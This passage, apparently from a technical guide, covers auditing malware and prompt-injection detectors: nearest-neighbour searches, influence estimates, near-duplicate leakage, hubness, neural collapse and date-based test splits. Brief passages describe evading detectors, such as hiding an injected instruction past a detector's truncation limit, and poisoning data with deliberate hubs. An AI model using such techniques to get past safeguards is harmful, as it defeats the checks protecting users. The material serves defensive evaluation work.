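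### The nearest examples may not be the ones that matter

*Datamodels* (2022) describes training many networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and fitting a formula for each test image. The formula gives every training image a weight, and the sum of a group's weights predicts how much removing that group would hurt the network's score on the test image. This makes it possible to directly compare how close a training image is to the test image with how much the network's score depends on it.

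The researchers then looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a test image. For 20% of the 300 test images they tried, the formula found a group of fewer than 40. To check, they retrained networks without the chosen groups, and the networks misclassified more than 90% of the test images.

They repeated the search with three other ways of choosing which images to remove: distance in the embedding space of a pretrained network, and two approximations of influence explained below. Even the best of the three needed more than 600 images per test image to reach the same 20%. An auditor who removed the 40 nearest neighbours and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the prediction didn't depend on any small group.

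Still, closeness and dependence are related. The training images with the largest weights, positive or negative, consistently looked like the test image. Nearest neighbours are a sensible place to look for influential examples, but some of them won't be influential, and the list will leave out some examples that are.

Wrong labels had a stronger effect than missing examples. For half of the test images, changing the labels of 35 chosen training images was enough to change the prediction. If an auditor finds a cluster of wrongly labelled neighbours, correcting their labels and retraining may therefore reveal more than deleting them.

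### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed approximations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to modern classifiers. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test sample would change if one of the *n* training examples were missing:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(test) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(example)

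Here *g* is the gradient of the loss, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the parameters. A positive result means removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helping. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers, where a positive score means the model would be less confident without the example.

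Gradient tracing, or TracIn, follows the training process instead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimate how much each training step on an example reduced the loss on the test sample. In practice they use a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

influence ≈ sum over checkpoints of learning rate × *g*(example) · *g*(test)

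The learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is 0.1 and the products at three checkpoints are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.1 × (3.0 + 1.0 + 0.2) = 0.42. This method is similar to the gradient cosine discussed earlier, but it keeps the lengths of the gradients and adds up several stages of training.

### Where the approximations go wrong

The classical influence formula assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that large networks usually have no such unique solution and that *H* may have no inverse. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for deep networks such as ResNet-50. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran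 and colleagues say the reason for this fragility is unclear and examine the tests used to validate the estimates.

A common fix is to replace *H* with a matrix that always has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the modified method estimates what would happen if somebody adjusted the finished model to give the example less weight while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. An auditor asking about memorisation instead wants to know how a model trained without the example would behave.

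Estimating the influence of a group of training examples raises further problems. The standard estimate is the sum of the estimates for the group's members. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a sum near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that removing a whole group can change the model too much for an estimate based on small changes to be reliable.

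The second problem is probably more serious for near-duplicate families. With nine copies and λ = 3.5, the formula for the share covered has a slope of 3.5/12.5² ≈ 0.022 per copy. Multiplying the slope by nine gives a predicted loss of 20 points, but removing all nine copies lowers the share by 72. The estimate is too low because the slope gets steeper as copies are removed.

Gradient tracing can err in the other direction. It measures what each copy contributed during training, so several copies can all score highly even though the others would have compensated if any one had been removed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the exact version assumes training on one example at a time, which is too slow in practice. Using only some checkpoints may also reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

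Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence functions for the last layer only, because the full method takes so long. Feldman and Zhang found little memorisation when they retrained only that layer, so such scores may miss much of the effect. Influence estimates are most useful for choosing which examples to remove before retraining.

### StepGuard: filtering the data and training again

*StepGuard* is a guardrail that judges whether an AI agent's tool calls are safe. In August 2026, its developers combined a neighbour search with retraining. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 3,000 synthetic examples, then trained it on 4,000 more by reinforcement learning. To check for leakage, they used a separate text encoder to find the nearest training example for each benchmark example.

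These are the average similarities to the nearest of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples, and the share of benchmark examples whose nearest neighbour was at 0.90 or above:

| Benchmark | User instruction, average | Tool descriptions, average | Instruction at 0.90 or above | Tools at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0% | 15.3% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0% | 9.4% |
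| ATBench | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| R-Judge | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0% | 25.1% |
| ASSE-Security | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0% | 0% |
| Within the training data | 0.78 | 0.90 | – | – |

The last row is the baseline described earlier, which compares training examples with each other. Every benchmark is below it, as were the 4,000 reinforcement-learning examples. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data generator produces safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, which may make the baseline unusually high.

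The instructions give little sign of near-copies, but the tool descriptions are much closer. That could be leakage, or it could simply mean that many email tools have similar descriptions. The developers recognised that similarity couldn't tell them whether the overlap had helped, so they removed every fine-tuning example that contained a tool with a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool. This left 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. They then trained two models with identical settings, one on each set:

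| Benchmark | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered | F1, all data | F1, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3% | 94.3% | 86.8 | 91.0 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% | 71.4% | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| ATBench | 64.1% | 67.2% | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| R-Judge | 87.4% | 90.6% | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Average | 79.2% | 80.9% | 80.9 | 81.1 |

Filtering did not systematically reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on one by 2.4 points, or about ten of 416 examples. The developers conclude that overlap with the benchmarks' tools is unlikely to be the main reason for the guardrail's performance.

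That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With only one model per condition, we can't separate the effect of filtering from chance differences between training runs. The averages also include all the benchmark examples. If removing the similar tools had lowered accuracy by 10 points on the 15.3% of TS-Bench-Dojo examples with a very close match, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.5 points. Scoring those examples separately would have been a more sensitive test.

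The filter also left in tools with a similarity just below 0.90, which may have been nearly as useful for training as the ones it removed. The developers filtered only the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't cover the reinforcement-learning stage of the final guardrail or anything Qwen3 had learned earlier. Even so, it directly tests whether the classifier depends on close training examples, which a table of similarities can't do.

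### Training on duplicates and on mere neighbours

An experiment can also add examples instead of removing them. Spiesberger and colleagues did this in a February 2026 study of language-model benchmarks, not security classifiers. They retrieved similar texts, had a language model judge which were true duplicates, and measured the effect of training on each kind. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on newly generated versions of half of a benchmark's problems and tested it on the other half. They also fine-tuned it on the closest non-duplicates in its training data.

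| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on MuSR (reasoning) | Accuracy on MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% |
| New versions of the other half's problems | 86.0–87.9% | 53.6% |
| Closest texts that weren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 48.8% |

The study concludes that duplication produces the gains and similarity alone doesn't. The MuSR result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. On MBPP, the difference between 53.6% and 48.8% is about the size of its standard error. The study clearly shows that duplicates can raise a score, but it doesn't test whether very similar texts that aren't duplicates can do the same.

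Accuracy also rose on problems that had no duplicate of their own. At a duplication rate the researchers consider realistic, accuracy on these problems was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training in all three models. An auditor who splits a test set by distance to the nearest neighbour could therefore count a sample as new even though training on other parts of the benchmark had helped the classifier with it.

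### How to test a security classifier

To find out whether a detector depends on a near-duplicate family, an auditor with access to the training process can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the test samples in question and find all their near-copies in the training set, using more than one kind of search. Even one or two missed copies can keep a prediction correct.
2. Remove the whole family and train the detector again from the start, several times with different random seeds.
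3. As a control, remove the same number of random examples with the same labels, ideally from the same sources.
4. Compare the detectors on the chosen samples, and on other samples that carry out the same attack but aren't near-copies.

The last comparison matters because a detector can learn something general from a family. Suppose the removed apps were the only ones in the training set that send texts to premium numbers. If the retrained detectors miss only further rebuilds of those apps, the original relied on close copies. If they also start to miss unrelated apps that send premium texts, the original had learned something about the behaviour.

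The number of training runs limits how small an effect the test can detect. With 25 runs per condition and a yes-or-no result for one sample, the standard error of the difference can be as high as √(0.25/25 + 0.25/25) ≈ 0.14. The auditor can reduce this error by testing many samples from different families, or by comparing the detectors' scores instead of their final labels.

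## When do nearest neighbours mislead or miss something?

Nearest neighbours are most reliable when the index contains a close copy of the query and least reliable when it contains nothing similar. The search returns a list in both cases, and the two can look equally convincing. Lists can also mislead because of how developers trained the classifier, what the embedding leaves out, how people read examples, or which training data the auditor can get. A quick check catches most of these problems.

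### When everything is about equally far away

An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, and distances behave oddly in so many dimensions. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that the distance from a query to the farthest point can approach the distance to the nearest one as the number of dimensions grows. This happens if distances vary less and less compared with their average:

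variance of (distance / average distance) → 0

Independent dimensions with the same distribution meet this condition, and so do some sets of correlated ones. In a one-dimensional simulation with a million random points, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far away. The effect also appeared in a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one.

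However, distances stay distinct if the data vary in only a few directions, even when many numbers describe each item. They also stay distinct if the query has a near-copy in the index or falls inside a tight cluster. Near-duplicate families in security data are tight clusters, so an audit can still find them. A new kind of attack may fall outside every cluster, and then even which cluster is nearest means little.

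Beyer and colleagues didn't test security classifiers or trained embeddings. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, studied up to 10,000 dimensions, but again with randomly generated points. An auditor can easily measure the effect in a particular detector by comparing each query's nearest neighbour with a typical training example. Here are two invented queries, with all embeddings scaled to length 1:

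| Query | Cosine, nearest | Cosine, typical | Distance, nearest | Distance, typical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt app | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.18 | 4.8 |
| New kind of app | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.1 |

The second app's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than an example picked at random, so there is little point in asking what the two have in common.

The typical cosine differs so much between spaces that it has to be measured. For unrelated random embeddings centred on zero, cosines are usually within a few multiples of 1/√*m* from zero, where *m* is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, 1/√*m* is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.3 would be unusually high. Real embeddings often aren't centred. In Fomin's study of prompt classifiers, activations for prompts from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.662.

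Lopez Fune also looks at the gap between the two highest similarities. If a harmless change to the query moves the scores by more than that gap, the neighbours may swap places. An auditor can test this by adding a blank line to a prompt or padding to a program, then searching again. It doesn't matter if two rebuilds of the same app swap places, but if the change fills the list with unrelated examples, the neighbours aren't worth interpreting.

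### Examples that turn up in every list

A hub can make unrelated queries look as if they share a cause. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured hubs by counting how often each point occurs in the other points' lists:

*N*ₖ(*x*) = number of points that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours

The average of this *k*-occurrence count is always *k*, because every point has exactly *k* neighbours. What reveals hubs is the skew of the counts:

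skew = average of (*N*ₖ − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

Suppose five points have *N*₁ counts of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. The mean is 1, the average cubed difference from the mean is (−1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 8)/5 = 1.2, and the standard deviation is √1.2 ≈ 1.10. The skew is therefore 1.2/1.10³ ≈ 0.9. A symmetrical set of counts has a skew of 0.

For 10,000 uniformly distributed random points, the skew rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Points near the centre of the data are a little closer to everything else, and this difference grows with the number of dimensions. In real data, hubs tend to lie near the centres of clusters. Radovanović and colleagues found some skew in most of the 50 real datasets they examined. The skew depended more on how many directions the data really varied in than on how many numbers described each point. The dataset closest to security, spambase,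 describes emails with 57 hand-made features and had a skew of 1.92.

Hubs also occur in trained text embeddings. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured them in several encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which *ESLD* used to look for paraphrased prompts. They then applied a correction and checked how often neighbours predicted a text's topic wrongly. These are the results for that encoder:

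| Texts | Skew | Skew, corrected | Error | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.53 | 1.98 | 29.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News | 1.81 | 1.54 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 2.02 | 1.78 | 25.1% | 25.0% |

The same encoder had severe hubs on one collection and mild ones on the other two, so an auditor can't assume that an encoder's reported skew applies to prompts. None of these studies measured hubs in the hidden layers of a security classifier.

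Some of the largest hubs in 20 Newsgroups were blank texts. Of 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces, ten appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists each, while 252 appeared in none. Each list held ten neighbours, so the search was probably breaking ties between identical embeddings the same way each time. Removing exact copies from the index would prevent this.

An audit can be misled by a training example that keeps turning up as a neighbour of queries with nothing in common. Auditors can find such examples by counting how often each training example appears across all the test queries and reading the most frequent ones. With 10,000 queries, ten neighbours each and 100,000 training examples, the average count is 1, so an example that appears 400 times needs an explanation. It may be a blank file or belong to a family of near-duplicates that is common in the test set. If the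 400 queries resemble one another, the high count reflects the data and isn't an artefact.

Some training examples never appear in any neighbour list. *HypRAG* (2026) reports that one version of a text-search model never retrieved 97.45% of 100,000 passages. The 6,980 queries returned ten results each, or 69,800 in total, so even a perfectly even search would have left out at least 30% of the passages. An auditor who reads only neighbour lists will miss wrong labels among the examples that never appear in them. Reading a random sample of the index as well can catch some of these.

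Searching for everything above a fixed similarity also helps. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't arise when points count as neighbours only within a fixed distance. Broken data can still produce false matches above the threshold, as blank frames did in the face-recognition audit described earlier. The free software *scikit-hubness* (2019) can measure hubs and correct for them. One correction, mutual proximity, replaces the distance between two points with an estimate of how likely they are to be each other's nearest neighbours. Because this correction changes the distances, the auditor should keep the uncorrected list as evidence of what the classifier treats as similar.

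*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that attackers can create hubs on purpose, so an example from an untrusted source that appears very often as a nearest neighbour may be an attempt to poison the data.

### When cosine depends on an arbitrary scale

Two models can make identical predictions but have different nearest neighbours for the same query. Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer has two numbers, and the query is (1, 1), training example P is (1, 0) and training example Q is (0, 1). P and Q both have a cosine of 0.71 with the query. Now multiply the first number by 10 in every embedding and divide the classifier's weight for it by 10. Every score stays the same, but the query becomes (10, 1) and P becomes (10, 0), so P's cosine rises to 0.995 and Q's falls to 0.10. Scaling the second number instead would make Q the nearest neighbour.

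Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this can happen in linear models that recommend items to users. These models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings. They compared two common ways of penalising large values during training. One penalises only the product of the two sets of embeddings. This leaves the scale of each dimension free, and in an extreme case one choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The other penalises each set separately, which makes the cosines unique but doesn't guarantee that they are the most meaningful ones.

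Their experiments used simulated data. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own penalty, but didn't test this. A trained detector has one definite set of embeddings, so its cosines are well defined, but those cosines may partly reflect training settings that don't affect its predictions.

Some evidence suggests that cosine can mislead in deep models. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines from the language model BERT understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. Nielsen and Hansen describe earlier work on "rogue dimensions", a few numbers in each embedding that dominate the cosine but matter little to the model's decisions.

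The symptom is a list that changes a great deal when the auditor rescales the dimensions. Two checks are simple:

- Divide each dimension by its standard deviation across the index and search again. This cancels any arbitrary scaling of single dimensions, though it also gives more weight to dimensions that contain only noise.
- Multiply each number in the last hidden layer by the classifier's weight for it. In the example above, the factor of 10 cancels out. Two samples are then close if the same dimensions push their scores in the same direction. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe an existing method that finds neighbours this way.

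The problem is smaller if the developers trained the model with cosine similarity, one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest. Malware embeddings built for comparison, such as those in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, are closer to this case than an ordinary detector's hidden layer is.

### When training squeezes each class into a point

The order of the neighbours may mean little if all the training examples with one label have almost the same embedding. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this in image classifiers that are trained further after their training error has reached about zero. In the last hidden layer, the examples of each class converge on their average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible. Once the overall average is subtracted, the cosine between any two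 of *C* class averages approaches −1/(*C* − 1). With two classes that is −1, so malicious and benign examples would end up at opposite points. The classifier's decision then amounts to choosing the nearest class average.

The neighbours' labels would agree almost perfectly in such a space, but this would only repeat the classifier's decision. A flagged app would be almost equally far from every malicious training app, so tiny differences in distance would determine which ten were its nearest neighbours.

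Papyan and colleagues studied neural collapse in three types of network, using seven image datasets with classes of equal size. Security data often don't meet those conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists balanced classes and consistent labels among the requirements for neural collapse, but malware datasets can contain apps with identical features and opposite labels. Even when the training examples collapse, new inputs may not. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

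Prasad and Chawla didn't measure collapse in the malware detector they tested, but their results hint at it. On average, 94.5 of a file's 100 nearest neighbours shared its label, with a standard deviation of 16. The standard deviation would be only 2.3 if each neighbour matched independently with probability 0.945, and 22.8 if the neighbours in each list either all matched or all didn't. The real figure is much closer to the second, so most lists must contain nearly all matches and a few must contain mostly mismatches. This is what one would expect if files land in one of two well-separated groups, though such groups can form without full collapse.

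A collapsed layer may still retain useful detail. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network until its embeddings appeared to have collapsed. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the small differences that remained. A plain neighbour search may not distinguish those classes, however. In a similar test, Hanawa and colleagues' search often returned examples from the wrong original class.

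An auditor should suspect collapse if the similarities barely fall down the list, for example from 0.9993 for the nearest neighbour to 0.9990 for the hundredth. A large near-duplicate family can produce the same pattern, so the auditor has to read some of the neighbours. If they are unrelated programs, two further checks can help:

- **Train the classifier again with a different random seed** and compare the lists. If a class has 50,000 examples, two random lists of 100 would share 0.2 examples on average. An overlap of 60 would show that the order reflects something stable, while an overlap of one or two would suggest that it is mostly noise.
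- **Search in earlier layers.** Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that collapse generally increases with depth. But almost all of the loss of variation within classes occurred in the shallower layers, so going back one layer may not be enough. The auditor may need to go back several, where neighbours depend more on the raw input and less on what the classifier learned.

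### What the embedding leaves out

An embedding can't separate two inputs that differ only in something the model never received. A common cause is truncation, which cuts off a long text at a fixed length. The detectors that Liu compared have documented limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

Suppose a detector reads only the first 512 tokens of a 3,000-token web page, and an attacker puts an instruction at token 2,500. The page has the same embedding with and without the instruction, so its nearest neighbour may be the harmless original, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1. A long document can weaken the effect of an attack that the detector does read, but here the attack has no effect on the embedding at all.

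If the detector cut the text, the auditor has found a weakness, because the detector can't catch that attack. But if a separate encoder cut it, the identical embeddings don't show whether the detector has this weakness, since it may have read the whole page. Some detectors split long inputs into segments instead of discarding the end, and for these the auditor should search with the segment that triggered the alarm.

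The symptom is a similarity of 1, or very near 1, between clearly different inputs. To find the cause, the auditor can compare the input's length with the model's limit, then delete the suspicious passage and compute the embedding again. If the embedding doesn't change, the model never received the passage. For malware features, the auditor can instead list the differences between the original files and check whether any feature records them.

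How the input is formatted also matters. Some detectors expect a particular template, and Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, also expects markers for the role and source of the text. An auditor who leaves out the template or markers will search with embeddings that the detector never produces in use.

A representation can also keep too little information to tell unrelated texts apart. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* first removed overlapping training data by comparing runs of four characters, but switched to runs of three words because the first rule discarded 92–96% of the candidate examples. When a search flags nearly everything, an auditor should test it on pairs known to be unrelated before concluding that the data are full of copies.

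### A nearest neighbour for every input

If a detector trained only on Windows programs receives a photograph, the search will still return ten Windows programs. They may all be malicious, which would give a neighbour label agreement of 1. Every result therefore needs to show the similarity alongside the labels, and how it compares with the usual similarity between training examples. For example, if the nearest of ten malicious neighbours has a similarity of 0.61, but 99% of training examples have a neighbour above 0.80, that would suggest the input is unlike the training data.

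The distance between a query and its neighbours is often informative even when the order of the neighbours isn't. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) presents a detector for unfamiliar images, based on the observation that they tend to lie away from the clusters that familiar images form. A collapsed space could therefore be good for noticing that a query is unlike any of the malicious apps, even if it is poor for choosing which of them to read.

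An unfamiliar input can be close to training examples in the classifier's own embedding space. If a prompt-injection detector reacts mainly to the word "ignore", it may place a new attack containing that word near old ones. Repeating the search on raw features or with a separate encoder would reveal the difference.

### People see patterns in striking pairs

Someone who sees a flagged program next to three malicious ones will usually find a feature they share, but the classifier may not have used it. User studies give reasons to be cautious about assuming it did.

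Ford and Keane asked 98 people to judge whether a network had correctly classified 36 images of handwritten digits, half of which it had misclassified. The digits were in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. One group saw each image's three nearest neighbours, and the other saw three typical examples of the class that the network had predicted. The group that saw nearest neighbours rated the wrong classifications as more correct, with an average of 2.83 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for the other group. The two groups rated the correct classifications nearly the same, at 4.35 and 4.33.

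The neighbours probably made mistakes harder to see because they were chosen to resemble the query. A badly written digit will have other badly written digits as neighbours, so the classification looks reasonable. The typical examples were farther from the query, which made the mismatch easier to notice. Both groups saw examples, so the study can't show whether nearest neighbours are better or worse than no explanation.

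*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show examples with ones that highlight features. People relied on the AI's advice more appropriately with examples, but good examples could make them overconfident when the advice was wrong. The paper cites a study by Morrison and colleagues in which domain experts were more easily misled this way than other people. A malware analyst's expertise may therefore not prevent this overconfidence.

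There is little evidence from security work on whether analysts judge a classifier better when they can see its nearest neighbours. Two 2024 studies are related, but neither tested this. *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (2024) recruited six malware analysts from four organisations, but it used explanations written by a language model, not neighbours. *AIDE* (2024) shows people examples with the same label and with the opposite label, for both texts and images. Its user study had 33 participants and no control group.

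An auditor can test their interpretations of neighbour lists by mixing in decoy lists of random training examples with the same labels. A colleague who doesn't know which lists are real then tries to name what the examples in each list have in common. If the colleague finds a convincing shared feature in 18 of 20 real lists and 15 of 20 decoys, the explanations are mostly guesswork. If they find one in 18 real lists but only 2 decoys, the real lists contain a pattern worth following up.

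The auditor should then turn the suspected feature into a prediction and test it on new samples. For example, if the auditor suspects from the neighbours that a detector reacts to a certain packer, the prediction is that the detector will flag harmless programs more often when they are packed with it than when they are not. It also helps to show the ordinary neighbours alongside typical examples of the predicted class and the nearest examples with the opposite label.

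### When the training data are private

An outside auditor can't build the right index for most of the detectors that Liu compared, and has to use a substitute, such as the public datasets named in a detector's documentation.

A match in one of those datasets is good evidence of overlap if the documentation confirms that the developers trained on that dataset. Finding no matches is much weaker evidence that there is no overlap. Suppose an auditor finds close copies of 5% of the test prompts in public datasets that make up 60% of the training data. If the matches are real, the overlap is at least 5%. Scaling this up to 5/0.6 ≈ 8% would be wrong, because the private 40% may contain none of the test prompts or nearly all of them.

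Even developers with full access can miss overlap between training and test data if they don't check every test set. While building its training data, the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* team compared candidate examples with four of its own test sets, but not with its set of Russian prompt injections. This helps explain the large overlap mentioned earlier.

An auditor can sometimes find a better substitute. Liu noticed that a detector called InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input in the comparison, which suggests that they are the same model. If so, an auditor can use PIGuard's published training data as the index for both. Similar scores aren't enough to justify this, because detectors trained on different data can behave similarly.

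Dates can rule out overlap between training and test data when a search can't. Liu also tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of tool outputs, partly because its training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out. Although those data are private, the model can't have trained on that benchmark's tasks or attack templates. An auditor can apply the same argument to a detector by writing new attacks after its release, provided they aren't reworded versions of older ones.

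## Should near-duplicates be removed from the test set?

An auditor has to set near-duplicates aside to measure how a detector handles new kinds of attack, but should keep them in to measure how many attacks it will catch in use, because attackers rebuild and reuse their malware. One evaluation can usually measure both if the auditor runs the detector on the full test set and scores the near-duplicates separately.

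### The case for removing them

Liu and colleagues point out that analysts have other tools for known malware, such as signatures (stored patterns that identify a known program). A detector is most useful for malware that nobody has recognised yet, so they consider its score on apps without a match in the training data more meaningful than its score on all apps.

A harder test also makes it easier to tell two good detectors apart. According to *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (2023), reliably detecting an improvement in one common type of model takes over 30 million files of ordinary malware data. The paper presents an algorithm that makes harder splits, with 160,000 training and 40,000 test samples. Detectors score lower on these splits, so a better one can score noticeably higher than the rest.

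### The case for keeping them

A detector in use has to classify every app, including near-duplicates and old malware. Chow and colleagues report that their industrial partners still see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

The case for removal depends on some other tool catching the copies. A list of known file hashes often misses them, because two apps can have identical features but different hashes. A signature might catch them, if somebody has written one that covers the new variant. Where the detector is the only defence against rebuilt malware, catching rebuilds is part of its job, and a test without them doesn't measure that part.

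Keeping near-duplicates in the test set gives a realistic score only if they are about as common there as in the data the detector will be used on. A random split can contain far too many, as it did with the malware images from MOTIF.

### Which duplicates count as leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers that had found errors in machine-learning research. The errors affected 329 studies in 17 fields, and every one of the 20 papers described some form of leakage. They sort leakage into eight types:

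- **Training and test data aren't properly separated.** The researchers have no test set, prepare both sets together, select features using both, or have duplicates across the two.
- **The model uses a feature it shouldn't have**, such as a stand-in for the answer.
- **The test set doesn't match the claim.** It contains data older than the training data, depends on the training samples, or comes from biased sampling.

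Liu and colleagues classify their matching Android apps as duplicates. They note that the survey's source for computer security, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, doesn't cover duplicates.

A test app also depends on the training set if it is a different file from a training app but has nearly the same features. Kapoor and Narayanan don't count this as leakage if the claim is about data with the same kind of dependence. They do count it in a study that trained and tested on tissue images from the same patients, because its claim was about new patients. A malware detector will keep receiving rebuilds of apps it trained on, so the test set can include near-duplicates when the claim is about next month's apps, but not when it is about new malware.

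Liu and colleagues call training on data from the future a flaw in every case, because no detector could be used that way.

### What each option measures

An auditor can combine several of these options:

| Option | What the score estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete close copies from the test set | Performance on inputs unlike the training data | The test set shrinks and its mix of samples changes |
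| Keep each family on one side of the split | Performance on new families | Some training data may be newer than the test data |
| Split by date | Performance in the months after training | Copies of older samples can still raise the score |
| Score each distance band separately | How performance changes as inputs become less familiar | The bands depend on the embedding and the thresholds |

Deleting copies of training samples doesn't remove repeats within the test set. If the test set contains 500 rebuilds of one new app, the detector's decision on that app counts about 500 times. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) describes a filter that picks an app at random, removes every other app within a fixed distance, and repeats. The filter removed almost half of the malware but far fewer benign apps, and most detectors scored lower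 on the filtered test set.

Keeping groups together can matter for benign files too. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.09% of benign files built with familiar programming tools. When Canale kept all the files built with one set of tools out of training, MalConv flagged 29.9% of those files. A split that kept only malware families together would not have revealed this weakness.

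### When families and dates conflict

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much dates matter. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two published detectors. DREBIN uses features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app's functions call one another. These are their F1 scores:

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
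|---|---|---|
| Random split, repeated ten times | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches real use. A random split probably puts at least one member of every malware family in the training set, and training on one variant may be enough for the detector to recognise many others. But Pendlebury and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drop came from losing these variants. Malware and ordinary apps also changed over those three years, which would lower the scores even if the dataset contained no near-duplicates.

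The original *TESSERACT* paper proposes three rules for testing malware classifiers. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malicious and benign apps in each test window must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use. The extended version (2024) encourages researchers in any area of security where the data change over time to check for the biases these rules are meant to prevent.

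The first rule conflicts with keeping families together. Suppose a malware family has 100 samples, 60 from before the cut-off date and 40 from after it. If all 100 go into the training set, the detector trains on the 40 samples from after the cut-off. If all 100 go into the test set, 60 are older than some of the training data, and the detector loses training examples that its developers would have had. Splitting the samples by date satisfies the rule but puts the family in both sets.

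The best compromise is to split by date and score known and new families separately. Suppose 20% of a month's malware comes from families absent from the training data. If the detector catches 98% of the malware from known families and 70% of the malware from new ones, it catches 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% ≈ 92% overall. That figure looks good, although the detector misses 30% of the samples from new families.

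### Which date should the split use?

Test sets split by date can still differ in difficulty. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow the rules in *TESSERACT*. Five detectors scored consistently higher on one than on the other. In the harder dataset, new malware families steadily replaced the ones in the training data, while the other showed no clear trend.

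Part of the problem is that an app has several dates. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored in the app's code file, which is supposed to show when somebody last changed it. Attackers can easily alter this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Using this date also means that old malware that reappears is counted in the year it was created.

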